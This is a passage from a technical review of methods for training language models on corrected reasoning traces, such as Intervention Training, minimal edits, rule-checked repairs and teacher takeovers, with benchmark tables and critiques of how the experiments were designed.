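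The three forms also differ in how far they move the text from the student's own way of writing. One measure is the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability that the student gives each token before training. A lower average means the text is closer to what the student would write. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured this in *InT* for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The average was lowest for the model's own traces with one step replaced, followed by its own full rewrites, then DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and finally reference solutions by people or Gemini. Most replacement steps were under 200 tokens, while a full trace averaged nearly 7,000.

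Models fine-tuned on the less probable texts chose tokens more randomly and solved fewer problems. That fits the idea that unfamiliar text disrupts what a model already does well, but the texts differed in quality and detail as well as in style, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

### Intervention Training

In InT, short for Intervention Training, the reviewer corrects reasoning by writing replacement steps. The same model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, produces the original reasoning, reviews it, and is trained on the corrected version. Yang and colleagues also give the model a reference solution when it reviews, on the assumption that comparing an attempt with a correct solution is easier than finding one.

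The method is for problems on which outcome-reward reinforcement learning makes no progress. If every attempt at a problem fails, each reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing. At the start of training on a set of Olympiad-level problems, this happened in more than 80% of the groups of attempts.

InT turns a failed attempt into training text as follows:

1. A program splits the attempt into numbered steps at the blank lines.
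2. The model reads the problem, the reference solution and the attempt, checks each step in a written log, and names the first critical error.
3. It writes a step to go in place of the wrong one, in the voice of the person solving the problem. The step should sketch the way forward without giving the exact answer.
4. It checks its draft against three questions. Does the draft contain the exact answer? Does it lack a key insight? Does it come later than the error? The model revises until it can answer no to all three.

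An error counts as critical only if it breaks the line of reasoning and the trace does not correct it later. Because of the second condition, the reviewer keeps self-repairs that a simpler reviewer would cut. Yang and colleagues also threw away the few corrections that still contained the final answer.

Keeping the prefix, meaning the steps before the first error, saves a lot of work. More than 60% of the first errors that Gemini 2.5 Pro identified came after the fiftieth step.

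### What the replacement step adds

To test the corrections before any training, Yang and colleagues took 334 competition problems that the model had failed in all of 128 attempts. They then let it try again from several starting points:

| Starting point | Problems solved at least once | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 40 | 0.098% |
| Prefix, wrong step removed | 31 | 0.073% |
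| Prefix and the original wrong step | 29 | 0.071% |
| Prefix and replacement step, reviewer without reference solution | 47 | 0.171% |
| Prefix and replacement step | 80 | 1.56% |
| The same, written by a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model | 101 | 2.87% |

Removing the wrong step did almost nothing, because the worker soon went wrong again. The improvement came from the content of the new step, and most of it depended on the reference solution. Without one, the reviewer had to correct reasoning about problems it couldn't solve, and the number of problems solved rose only from 40 to 47.

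In an earlier version of InT, finding the error helped more on its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed a 1.7-billion-parameter model's reasoning on 235 problems. The small model solved 98 of them from scratch, 120 when it continued from where Gemini cut off its reasoning, and 145 when it also had Gemini's replacement step.

The success rates are low because Yang and colleagues chose difficult problems and averaged over all attempts, including those on problems the model never solved. They describe 32 attempts per problem, or 10,688 in all, so a rate of 1.56% means about 167 successes, or about two for each of the 80 solved problems. Even one success among several failures is useful for reinforcement learning, because the attempts then receive different rewards. But a model that fails a problem 128 times may still solve it in the next few tries, as the 40 problems solved from scratch show, so the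 replacement step shouldn't get credit for all 80.

The lowest rates in the table can't come from 32 attempts per problem. Solving 29 problems even once each would give 0.27%, not 0.07%. The figures would fit 128 or more attempts per problem. If the starting points without a good correction did get more attempts, the table understates how much the correction helps.

A reasoning-tuned Qwen model of the same small size solved 73 problems with its own corrections. Its average success rate was higher, at 2.65%, but as a reviewer it often started solving the problem itself or left out the tags that mark the correction.

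Yang and colleagues also compared replacement steps with hints. The hints were random excerpts from the first third of the reference solution, so they were of little use for a late error, such as one in step 80. On 176 problems that the model had not solved in 16 attempts even with a hint, continuing the prefix with a hint solved 11, continuing from a replacement step solved 18, and using both solved 25.

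### How a correction gives away the answer

The sample correction that Yang and colleagues print shows that checking for the exact answer is a weak test. The problem asks for the smallest possible number of different blocks of 2,025 consecutive terms in an infinite sequence of integers that never settles into repetition. The answer is 2,026. The worker had claimed that a finite number of blocks would force the sequence to repeat, and answered infinity.

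The model's replacement step introduces the Fibonacci word, a sequence of zeros and ones that never settles into repetition, and states that it has exactly k + 1 different blocks of length k. Substituting 2,025 for k gives the answer, 2,026. The step passed the self-check because it doesn't contain that number. But the worker can now answer correctly without doing half of the problem, which is to show that no such sequence has fewer blocks. The step also includes a muddled remark that each block "appears exactly once in a certain pattern", although every block of the Fibonacci word recurs forever. The student learns this remark too, since the step becomes training text.

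Two features of the method make such leaks more likely. The self-check requires the reviewer to include every key insight without giving the answer, but on many problems the last insight is almost the answer itself. Yang and colleagues then keep a correction only if at least one of 32 continuations succeeds, and a correction that reveals more is more likely to pass. Of 4,048 hard problems, 1,076 passed this filter.

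Even a correction that hides the answer may contain an idea that the worker could not have reached. Nothing in the prefix suggests the Fibonacci word. The student learns to produce it at that point, which is useful only if it picks up a habit of looking for counterexamples rather than just memorising this one. Yang and colleagues found that, on two unseen Olympiad problems, the trained model questioned its early guesses where the original model did not. This is encouraging, but two examples are too few to be conclusive.

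The same difficulty arises in self-distillation, where one copy of a model sees private material, such as a worked solution, and teaches a student copy that doesn't see it. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of these methods, defines leakage as shortcuts that the student picks up in training but won't have at test time. It reports an experiment by Kara and Ersoy in which the teaching copy saw either the reference solution or a critique matched to the student's own steps. The critique gave results 5.27 points better, even though the reference solution was more complete.

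A worked solution can even be unnecessary. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) compared teachers that saw a worked solution with teachers that saw only the problem, and those that saw only the problem often did as well or better. The gains depended on whether the teacher reasoned at length, so a student's higher score doesn't prove that it learned anything from the solution. When Yang and colleagues tested corrections, 80 problems were solved with access to the reference solution and 47 without it, but they didn't train a student on corrections written without it.

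Visible leaks are easier to track. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) counted how many of a student's traces revealed private material in evaluations on TauBench, a test for tool-using agents, and found no increase as training went on. This kind of count would miss a hint as indirect as k + 1.

### Which part of the corrected trace to train on

After a correction, the developer has a prefix by the worker, a replacement step by the reviewer, and a continuation by the worker. InT trains on the first two only. If x is the problem, y₁, y₂ … are the worker's steps, and ỹₖ replaces the wrong step yₖ, the loss is

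−Σₜ₍ₜ<ₖ₎ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log p(ỹₖ | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁).

For the sales trace, k is 3. The student would learn to write steps 1 and 2 and then "57 / 4 = 14.25", and the training text would stop before the subtraction. No term pushes down "57 / 5 = 11.4" directly, but its probability falls as that of the better step rises. (The formula printed in the InT paper runs the sum up to k, which would train the model on the wrong step too. The text and the algorithm both leave it out.)

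Yang and colleagues compared this choice with three others on 235 problems, after fine-tuning and before any reinforcement learning:

| Training text | Problems solved | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix and replacement step | 202 | 7.71% |
| The same, including corrections that never led to a right answer | 196 | 5.06% |
| Replacement step without the prefix | 162 | 2.87% |
| Prefix, replacement step and continuation | 111 | 2.31% |

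The prefix matters because a correction applies only to the situation it was written for. If training doesn't reinforce the steps before the correction, the student may start the problem differently and make a different mistake, which the correction doesn't address.

The damage done by the continuation is more surprising, since it ends in a right answer. Yang and colleagues attribute it to copying one successful ending, which narrows the range of solutions the model explores in later reinforcement learning. Less variety would explain why the model solves fewer different problems, but it may not explain why the average success rate also fell by more than two thirds before reinforcement learning began. There are at least two other possible reasons. A continuation can run to thousands of tokens, so a 200-token correction becomes a small part of what the model learns. And on problems this hard,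 a successful continuation may be one lucky attempt in 32, with bad steps of its own.

This result may not hold if the developer does no reinforcement learning afterwards, because text that stops at the correction gives the student no examples of how to finish. The InT model could already finish its own traces, and was trained further to do so during reinforcement learning. A smaller student learning from another model's traces, as in T3LLM, has neither advantage.

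The one test of InT outside mathematics gives some support to this worry. In *EDIT*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to mark exam answers, and measured agreement with the correct marks on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. The untrained model averaged 0.727 across subjects. InT's fine-tuning lowered this to 0.681, and reinforcement learning brought it back to 0.731. The effect of fine-tuning varied by subject, and it raised the history score from 0.783 to 0.871 but cut the physics score from 0.693 to 0.427. The smallest subjects had only 25 to 30 test answers, so scores for single subjects are unreliable.

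Wu and colleagues' own method reached 0.781 with fine-tuning alone. To find the suspect step, it checks the probabilities that the model gives to each possible mark after each step. A step that moves the expected mark away from the correct one is a candidate for repair. The student then trains on complete corrected traces, mixed with traces that were correct from the start. The method differs from InT in too many ways to show that the continuations caused the difference in results, but they evidently did no great harm here.

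### Benchmark results after reinforcement learning

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the 1,076 corrected prefixes and then ran 400 steps of reinforcement learning. They compared the result with other uses of the same reference solutions. The first two columns give accuracy in one attempt, and the next two the share of problems solved at least once in eight:

| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | HMMT, Nov. 2025 | AMO-Bench | Apex Shortlist | Mean |
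|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 41.6% | 26.2% | 20.8% | 25.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 23.5% | 46.5% | 35.2% | 22.7% | 32.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with hints | 16.9% | 47.3% | 33.3% | 22.2% | 29.9% |
| Reference solutions first | 11.6% | 27.5% | 25.2% | 20.5% | 21.2% |
| Full rewrites first | 15.5% | 38.7% | 36.7% | 23.9% | 28.7% |
| InT first | 25.6% | 49.8% | 36.2% | 28.2% | 34.9% |

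InT adds 3 points to the score from reinforcement learning alone. The gain looks larger in the paper's averages, 33.7 versus 28.3, because they include the reward on the training problems. The paper's headline gain of nearly 14 points on IMO-AnswerBench is relative to the untrained model, and reinforcement learning alone accounts for almost 12 of those points. That test had 40 hand-picked problems, and other problems from the same benchmark were in the training pool.

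In the fifth row, which bears most directly on the form of the correction, the same model saw the same kind of reference solution but rewrote its whole attempt. Training on the rewrites left it 3 points below plain reinforcement learning. But a rewrite necessarily includes an ending, which the InT text doesn't. Given how much the continuation hurt results in the earlier comparison, the difference may depend more on where the training text stops than on who wrote it.

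### Edits of one or two tokens

Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, made corrections far smaller than a step. They wanted a model to obey instructions about its reasoning, such as to reason in Chinese, avoid commas or stay within a word limit. A script or GPT-5 found the first place where the trace broke the instruction and changed as little as possible, on average fewer than two tokens. The worker resumed from there until the next violation, and the cycle repeated up to ten times. The researchers discarded any trace that still broke the instruction after that.

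The correction loss applies only to the changed tokens. A second term keeps the model's probabilities on the rest of the trace close to their original values. The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B, with mathematics accuracy measured on 400 Olympiad-level problems without any reasoning instruction:

| Training | Instructions followed | New kinds of instruction followed | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
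| None | 13% | 2% | 61% |
| Complete traces by GPT-5 | 92% | 63% | 43% |
| Edited traces, loss on all tokens | 40% | 5% | 61% |
| The same edited traces, loss on edits | 87% | 68% | 57% |
| Edits renewed as the model changes | 97% | 34% | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning | 64% | 30% | 60% |

The third and fourth rows use identical traces, so the difference between 40% and 87% comes from the loss. When every token counts equally, the few corrected tokens have little influence among thousands that the model would have written anyway. No reinforcement learning followed, so training on the correction alone can work.

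The second row shows the drawback of moving far from the student's style. Training on GPT-5's complete traces taught the model obedience well but lowered its mathematics score by 18 points.

These edits correct form, which is easier to fix than bad reasoning. That may be why training on the prefix was unnecessary here, whereas InT did worse when the prefix was left out of training. Switching to Chinese is the right correction after almost any English opening, but a correction that supplies a missing case in a proof applies only to that proof.

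In a further experiment that was closer to real review, Yakovleva and colleagues trained the model to draft a reply, check it against a stated requirement, and revise it if necessary, with an editor that also corrected faulty checks. Compliance with single requirements rose from 85% to 96% for the kinds used in training, but fell slightly for other kinds. The model flagged and revised only 18% of its 631 faulty drafts, and 62% of those revisions worked, so finding the fault was again harder than fixing it.

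### Checking the cut against written rules

InT relies on the model's own judgement of where the error is. *CausalOPD* (Zhang, Wang and Liu, 2026) instead used explicit rules, in three fields where an expert can write them down: faults in ventilation systems, diagnosis of respiratory disease, and insider-trading cases. The student, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, writes each step in a fixed form that names the evidence, the rule applied and the resulting decision. A much larger Qwen model reviews each step against the rules and marks it verified, violated or unresolved.

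The trace is cut at the first step that breaks a rule, provided every earlier step has been verified. If the rules don't cover an earlier step, the trace isn't used in this training. The student receives the case, the verified steps before the cut, the broken rule and the few facts needed for the repair, but not the reference conclusion. The reviewer uses that conclusion to decide which repairs to keep.

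The student first learns from accepted repairs, with the loss computed on the repaired step and everything after it. InT does the opposite. Reinforcement learning then starts from the same point in the trace, with rewards for a valid repair, sound later steps, a correct conclusion and a complete trace. Training deals with errors of evidence first, then errors about the cause, then errors in the conclusion.

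On average, 83.2% of the trained student's traces were correct in every step, compared with 59.7% for a student trained on whole attempts corrected by the reviewer. Among answers with the right conclusion, the share with a false step fell from 15.7% to 4.4%. InT reviews only failed attempts, so it never examines answers that reach the right conclusion despite a false step.

Some of the gain comes from where the response is cut. Reinforcement learning with the same rewards over whole responses reached 64.4%, and starting from a random step gave only 41% of the benefit of starting from the first wrong step. The rules also matter, since the result dropped to 60.7% when the reviewer judged steps without them.

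Zhang and colleagues report that the rule-based review found the first wrong step in 97–98% of flawed traces, a much higher rate than general reviewers achieve on hard mathematics. This accuracy depends on having a field with a limited set of known causes and people willing to write the rules. Nobody has a comparable set of rules for Olympiad problems.

### Longer corrections during reinforcement learning

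A short correction depends on the student being able to complete the rest of the reasoning. In *PIVOT*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind InT, worked with puzzles that their student almost never solved. One was Survo, in which the player fills a grid with numbers so that the rows and columns add up to given totals. The student had 1.7 billion parameters and the teacher 4 billion.

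PIVOT brings in the teacher after a fixed number of tokens, without looking for an error. In two of every eight attempts, the student writes 512 tokens, the teacher writes up to 4,096 more, and the student finishes. The final answer earns the usual reward. An additional loss on the teacher's tokens measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token differ from the teacher's.

PIVOT averaged 35.6% accuracy across three kinds of puzzle, compared with 19.5% for the best competing method and less than 1% for reinforcement learning alone. It had little advantage on a set of hard mathematics problems, where it scored 23.1%, compared with 22.1% for the best alternative and 20.7% for reinforcement learning alone.

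Experiments on Survo suggest that letting a student continue from corrected text can fail if the student isn't also trained on the correction. When the teacher wrote the opening and the loss skipped those tokens, the student ended at 0.03%. Using openings from correct solutions raised this only to 0.14%. With a loss on the teacher's tokens, the student reached 59%. Without that loss, it had been learning to continue from good openings that it could not produce itself.

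Letting the student go first also helped. On Minesweeper puzzles, accuracy was 19.3% when the teacher stepped in after 512 tokens and 14.8% when the teacher wrote the opening. Waiting for 2,048 tokens gave only 12.5%, partly because the student then had too few tokens left to finish. Splitting the same amount of teacher text into more, shorter pieces lowered accuracy. On Survo, it fell from 50.7% with two long corrections per problem to 33.5% with eight short ones.

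Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *MInTRL*, got good results from much shorter corrections. Their reviewer reads a mathematics attempt every 512 tokens, up to four times, and can replace the text from the first wrong step with at most 64 tokens of its own, after which the worker continues. The method beat the strongest alternative by up to 9.4 points on tests of mathematics and programming, and a moderate amount of correction worked best. Because the reviewer makes mistakes, Chen and colleagues reward the outcome instead of having the worker copy the corrections, and they switch the reviewer off after the early part of training.

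They also give a simple argument for correcting few tokens. Suppose the worker gives every correct next token a probability of at least ν. A trace with N corrected tokens can be up to (1/ν)ᴺ times less likely than the traces the worker finds alone. With ν = 0.01 and three corrected tokens, that is a factor of a million. Once a trace becomes too unlikely, the worker can no longer learn from it, but nobody knows the threshold in advance.

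The two results probably differ because the student models started at different levels of ability. A small correction at the right step is enough for a model that already solves some of its problems, but a model that solves none needs to see a longer passage of correct reasoning.

### Leaving the mistake in view

Except for PIVOT, which leaves the student's opening unchanged, these methods remove the wrong text. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) keeps it so that the student learns to recover from its own mistakes. The method trains in two stages on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected. In the first stage, the student sees a correct prefix and learns to prefer a correct next step to a wrong one. In the second, the prefix already contains the wrong step, and the student learns to prefer correcting it to continuing from it.

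For the sales trace, the second stage would show the student steps 1 and 2 and then "57 / 5 = 11.4". The preferred text would be a phrase that flags the mistake, followed by "57 / 4 = 14.25". The rejected text would be "30 − 11.4 = 18.6". The loss is

−log σ(β(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻)),

where Δ⁺ is the change in the log-probability of the preferred text since the start of the stage, Δ⁻ is the same for the rejected text, β sets the strength of the effect, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The wrong step appears only as context, so this loss doesn't teach the student to write it. That avoids the problem with the T3LLM prompt, whose training text includes the mistakes.

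The second stage used 8,416 examples. In one version, GPT-4o added an explanation of each error between the flag and the correct step. Across seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, accuracy on MATH rose by an average of 1.1 points without explanations and 1.4 with them. The first stage alone had raised it by 0.9 points, so learning to correct mistakes added little on MATH. The gains were larger on two sets of problems from outside the training data, but those sets have only 385 and 272 questions.

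The stages have to come in this order. When one 7-billion-parameter model skipped the first, its MATH score fell from 55.6% to 53.1%.

Correcting more often didn't make a model more accurate. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 50% and 55% of its wrong steps when trained with two earlier methods based on supervised fine-tuning, and scored just under 49% on MATH with each. When trained with the two-stage method with explanations, it flagged 36% but scored 51.7%.

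## Continuing the reasoning after a correction

After the correction, a model still has to finish the solution, and it must build on text it did not write. In T3LLM, the worker continues from the reviewer's comment. In InT, it continues from the reviewer's replacement step, and only 1.56% of these attempts succeeded on the hardest problems. In Critic-CoT, the reviewer, a stronger model, takes over and extends the weaker model's prefix. Reasoning models get little practice at this because most of their training has them reason alone from start to finish.

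### Recovering from a misleading passage

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested how 15 open reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, respond to text inserted into their reasoning traces. Their recoverability test starts from a problem the model can solve. They cut the model's trace partway through, add the words "Wait. Let me think", and paste in the opening fifth of the same model's reasoning about a different problem. The model then writes the rest, and it recovers if it abandons the pasted reasoning and still answers the original question correctly.

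The main test used 200 mathematics problems that every model had solved in all of eight attempts. With the pasted passage, the models solved 74.9% of them on average. Skill at solving problems was a poor guide to skill at recovering, as these examples show (the first column averages five mathematics benchmarks):

| Model | Accuracy without interference | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9% | 98.4% |
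| LIMO-32B | 67.3% | 29.3% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3% | 69.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5% | 79.7% |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6% | 33.4% |

AM-Thinking-32B was the best solver of the 15 models but the second worst at recovering. The average was lower on programming problems, at 59.1%. Passages from other models did about as much harm as the model's own, so unfamiliar wording is probably not the cause.

Recovery was hardest when the passage came at the start of the trace. R1-Qwen-32B, which was trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, recovered 21.0% of the time there, but 70.5% of the time when it had already written a fifth of its trace. When Li and Goyal left the first paragraph in place, which usually restates the problem, the model's recovery rate at the start rose to 74.5%, and 12 of the 15 models recovered at least 83.5% of the time overall. This favours cutting a trace at its first wrong step, because the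 part that is kept nearly always includes the opening.

The pasted passage disrupts the reasoning more crudely than a reviewer would. A bad correction concerns the right problem, and the test can't show whether that makes it easier to recover from or more persuasive.

Li and Goyal also fine-tuned small Qwen2.5 models on traces from AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, using only traces with right answers. The three teachers solve problems about equally well. After 300 training steps, the models trained on AM-Thinking-32B's traces solved about as many problems as the others but recovered significantly less often. A reviewer that checks answers or steps would not catch this weakness, because it comes from how the teacher reasons, not from any mistake it makes.

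Reinforcement learning removed the difference. It raised the recovery rate of AM-Thinking's students by 15 to 29 points, while their accuracy rose by only 5 to 8. Li and Goyal suspect this is because reinforcement learning exposes a model to its own failed attempts and rewards it for recovering from them, whereas the fine-tuning traces contained only successes. They did not test that explanation.

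### Building on a stronger model's reasoning

The guidability test measures whether a model can use good reasoning that it could not have produced. Li and Goyal chose problems that a model had solved at most once in eight attempts. They put the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of a stronger model's trace at the start of the model's own reasoning and let it finish. The stronger models were DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and QwQ-32B. Ten of the 15 models had enough such mathematics problems for the test.

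On the problems that were too hard for all ten models, success rates averaged between 3.0% and 9.2%. Some of those successes might have come without help, since the test can include problems that a model solves one time in eight. The best model solved only 14.2% of the problems even when given 80% of the stronger model's trace.

Each model did better on its own set of unsolved problems, where the averages ranged from 19.7% to 35.0%. But 18.6% of the passages already contained the answer. When the smallest R1-distilled model received 80% of a trace, 46.2% of the passages contained the answer, and the model got 43.0% of the problems right. So at least sometimes it gave a wrong answer even though the passage contained the right one.

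Programming scores were higher, up to 47.3% on the shared problems, but much of that was copying too. Li and Goyal made the models answer immediately after the passage, without further reasoning. With 80% of a trace, the same small model scored 66.0% this way, but only 60.8% when it was free to continue reasoning.

Having to continue another model's text doesn't by itself explain these failures. On problems that the models could already solve every time, they finished at least 98% correctly from another model's opening. Li and Goyal conclude that guidance does not help models exceed their own limits. Another possible explanation is that the openings ended before reaching a useful idea, since they were cut at a fixed length and the first part of a long trace often tries ideas that lead nowhere. In the InT experiments, where the reviewer had a reference solution and chose its step to fit the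 error, a single replacement step doubled the number of problems solved. Whether help addresses the worker's specific difficulty may matter more than how much help it gets.

### Criticism that changes nothing

A worker can also fail to use good advice. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on 4,181 competition problems from Omni-MATH in *Precise but Uncoupled*. (They are not the groups behind InT and PIVOT.) They compared two ways of organising a team in which every member was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

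The first team is a pipeline. A planner breaks the problem down, a worker writes an answer, and a reviewer either approves the answer or sends it back with a diagnosis and instructions for fixing it. The worker receives this feedback in a separate advice field. In the second team, three equal members take turns in a shared conversation. Once there is a current answer, each member can approve it, reject it or propose a revision, and the team submits an answer only when all three approve. Each team can submit up to three answers per problem to a grader, which gives a hint after a failed attempt.

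| | Pipeline | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that concerned a wrong answer | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Wrong answers that drew a warning | 75.4% | 87.2% |
| Valid warnings after which the answer changed | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Valid warnings that led to a right answer | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Right answers kept despite a false warning | 92.1% | 70.8% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline's reviewer was the more reliable judge, but the worker kept its answer after two thirds of the reviewer's valid warnings. In one case, the reviewer supplied a corrected answer, but the pipeline still submitted the old one.

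The third row, critique uptake, measures less than its name suggests. A warning counts as valid if the answer was wrong, even if the reviewer hadn't found the real mistake, and the answer counts as changed even if the new one is also wrong. Only the worker can change the answer in the pipeline, but a critic in the discussion can replace the current answer with its own, so some of the 93.5% is rewriting by critics rather than response to criticism.

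A model that readily acts on warnings will also act on some false ones. Within a single attempt, the discussions corrected 25.7% of the wrong first answers but made 6.5% of the right ones wrong, while the pipeline corrected 11.0% and made 3.5% wrong. Because right answers were common, the net gains were close, at 6.7 points for the discussions and 5.8 for the pipeline. The discussions also used about 50% more tokens.

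### Making the worker respond

Yang and colleagues tried two changes to the pipeline. In one, the worker had to begin its reply with a sentence acknowledging the reviewer's comment. In the other, the comment appeared in the worker's main context beside the current answer, instead of in the separate field.

| Version | Uptake | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original pipeline | 33.6% | 85.2% |
| Forced acknowledgement | 20.0% | 82.5% |
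| Comment in the main context | 24.7% | 86.3% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives slightly lower uptake for the two variants, 17.5% and 22.7%.)

Forced acknowledgement probably failed because the worker could easily satisfy the instruction by repeating the criticism, then give the same answer as before. The share of wrong first answers that stayed the same after review rose from 48.8% to 79.2%.

Moving the comment into the main context raised the share of problems solved by 1.1 points over the original pipeline, but uptake was lower. Yang and colleagues suggest that this version solved some problems before the stage at which uptake is measured, which would leave the harder cases in the count. They take the improvement over forced acknowledgement as a sign that direct presentation helps, but the comparison is weak because forced acknowledgement had made things worse. The main evidence for putting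 a comment next to the text it criticises is therefore the small gain in problems solved.

More rounds of review before each submission also raised the final score to 86.3%. But with the extra rounds, the worker changed a right answer to a wrong one 18% of the time after a false warning, up from 8%.

A smaller repeat with Google's Gemma 3 gives a reason not to treat uptake as a goal in itself. On 835 problems, answers changed after 9.2% of valid warnings in the pipeline and 74.2% in the discussion, but the pipeline solved more problems, 65.6% against 58.7%. A worker that ignores nearly all warnings is rarely misled by false ones. Developers want a worker that responds to valid warnings much more often than to false ones, and the difference was not large enough in either system to settle which is better.

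### Taking over another model's work

A reviewer that continues the trace itself doesn't depend on the worker to act on its comment, but it inherits the worker's reasoning. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, studied this kind of takeover in coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands over many steps. One model started on each of 500 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, and a second took over after a set number of steps. For each level of difficulty, Ganz and colleagues chose seven switching points, ranging from the step by which 5% of the first model's solo runs had ended to the step by which half had.

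The experiments paired a cheap model with a stronger one from the same company: Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. The second model always kept the first one's file edits. It received either the full record of the first model's reasoning and actions, a summary, or no record.

On the tasks that reached a switch, Haiku alone solved 60.7% and Opus alone 79.2%. Opus solved 69.2% when it continued from Haiku's full record, so it recovered a little under half of the difference. This table gives the same measure for every combination, averaged over the seven switching points:

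| What the second model received | Opus after Haiku | Sol after Luna | Haiku after Opus | Luna after Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 47% | 36% | 50% | 79% |
| Summary by the first model | 60% | 40% | 56% | 72% |
| Summary by the second model | 49% | 40% | 42% | 75% |
| No record | 64% | 84% | 28% | 53% |

Working without the other model's record gave the strong model its best results and the weak model its worst. This fits with anchoring, since a weak model's record contains more errors for the strong model to follow, but Ganz and colleagues did not trace individual failures to anchoring.

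Restarting was often better than continuing. For the Claude pair, continuing from the full record cost $1.61 per task, partly because the long record made every later step more expensive. Discarding Haiku's work and having Opus start over cost $0.90, including the money already spent on Haiku, and kept Opus's full 79.2% solve rate. For the GPT pair, continuing was cheaper than restarting but solved far fewer tasks.

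Results were better on other kinds of task. When users revealed their requirements gradually, Claude's stronger model, working from the full record, recovered 86% of the difference. In web research, the stronger GPT model recovered 95.8%. A fact stays useful whichever model found it, but a wrong diagnosis of a bug can mislead the next model for the rest of the run. The web searches still cost more than restarting with the stronger model.

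These agents inherited all the earlier work, including its mistakes. A reviewer that cuts a trace at its first wrong step keeps only the part it believes is sound, so it should do better than Opus did with Haiku's full record, provided it finds the right step. The best option for strong coding agents was to keep the edits and drop the record. Mathematics has no exact equivalent, because the trace is both the work and the record of it. None of these experiments tried the nearest alternative, which would be to keep checked results, such as "the other months add up to 57", and discard the reasoning that produced them.

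### Restarting from the last sound step

Sometimes a failed trace needs no correction, because the same model would have succeeded if it had continued differently. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*. (This is not the group that compared corrected attempts with fresh solutions for distillation.) A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, wrote traces for problems from two American competitions. Gemini 3 Pro marked each paragraph as valid or invalid, with some human checking.

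Zhu and colleagues then cut the failed traces after the last valid paragraph before an error and had the model continue from there several times, without any hint. In more than 20% of the failed traces, at least one continuation reached the right answer. Those failures came from an unlucky choice, and a reviewer only had to identify where to cut. For the rest, the model needed either more tries or information it did not have.

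The figure is hard to use on its own because it depends on how many continuations the model gets, and the study does not compare them with the same number of fresh attempts. In the InT experiments, the worker solved slightly fewer of the hardest problems when it continued from a prefix with the wrong step removed than when it started from scratch.

More than 85% of the errors began in the first 30% of a trace. The model then usually continued with steps that followed from one another but depended on the mistake. If most traces go wrong this early, keeping the prefix saves little writing and is useful mainly because it keeps the text close to what the worker would write.

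The same group used these findings to build GUARD, a method that runs while the model is reasoning and needs no reviewer. At the start of each new step, GUARD checks whether the model is unusually uncertain about the next token. If so, the model writes three short continuations, one beginning "Wait," and another "Let me reconsider:", and GUARD keeps the one the model is least uncertain about. GUARD raised the small model's average over eight tests from 36.2% to 45.0%. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 8.5 points, but 6.8 of them disappeared when Zhu and colleagues turned off a rule that ends hesitant reasoning near the length limit. Much of the benefit therefore depends on stopping in time.

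### Deleting the failed branch or summarising it

A worker that returns to the last sound step can make the same mistake again. In the sales example, deleting "57 / 5 = 11.4" leaves the worker with a total of 57 and five months of data, as before. Leaving the whole failed branch in place avoids this but gives the worker more bad text to follow. A compromise is to replace the branch with a short summary, such as "Dividing 57 by 5 failed, because the total leaves out one of the five months."

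In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) trained models to use such summaries. Their method, Pyligent, first fine-tunes a model on correct solutions. The model then explores alternatives from various points in those solutions, and a program checks every step. Successful branches become training examples of how to continue, while failed ones become examples of going back, which teach the model to name the step to return to and say why.

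When the model goes back, the program deletes the failed branch and inserts a short note that summarizes what the model tried and why it failed. The model learns to continue after these notes but isn't trained to write them. On 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, adding the notes raised the solve rate for all trained variants. With notes, the best version solved 82% of a mixed set of puzzles, compared with 65% for a model trained only on correct solutions.

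Where the model returns to also matters. Beresnev and colleagues tested this with a hidden map, on which the model sees only the exits from its current position and may discover a wrong turn several moves after taking it. Going back one move is then not enough, and going back to the start wastes good moves. A model with 0.6 billion parameters solved 3.8% of the maps after training on correct routes. After Pyligent training, it solved 76.5%, and 47.7% of its returns went to exactly the right point, up from 23.2%.

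Training the models on the failed branches three times instead of once helped them choose better points to return to, but most of the fully trained versions solved fewer Sudoku puzzles. Choosing where to resume is evidently a separate skill from reasoning well after that point.

These tasks have exact rules, so the program can always detect that a branch has failed and identify why. In ordinary mathematics a reviewer would have to write the note, and the note could be wrong. Still, a note describing what the worker tried would fix a fault in the T3LLM procedure that the paper's main text describes, where the comment refers to a step the reviewer has deleted. The note would make sense without that step.

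What to leave in the text may depend on which model continues the reasoning. A summary helped the Sudoku model when it returned to its own work. In the coding-agent results, however, a strong model taking over from a weak one did better with no record of the earlier work than with a summary.

### When the developer can try again

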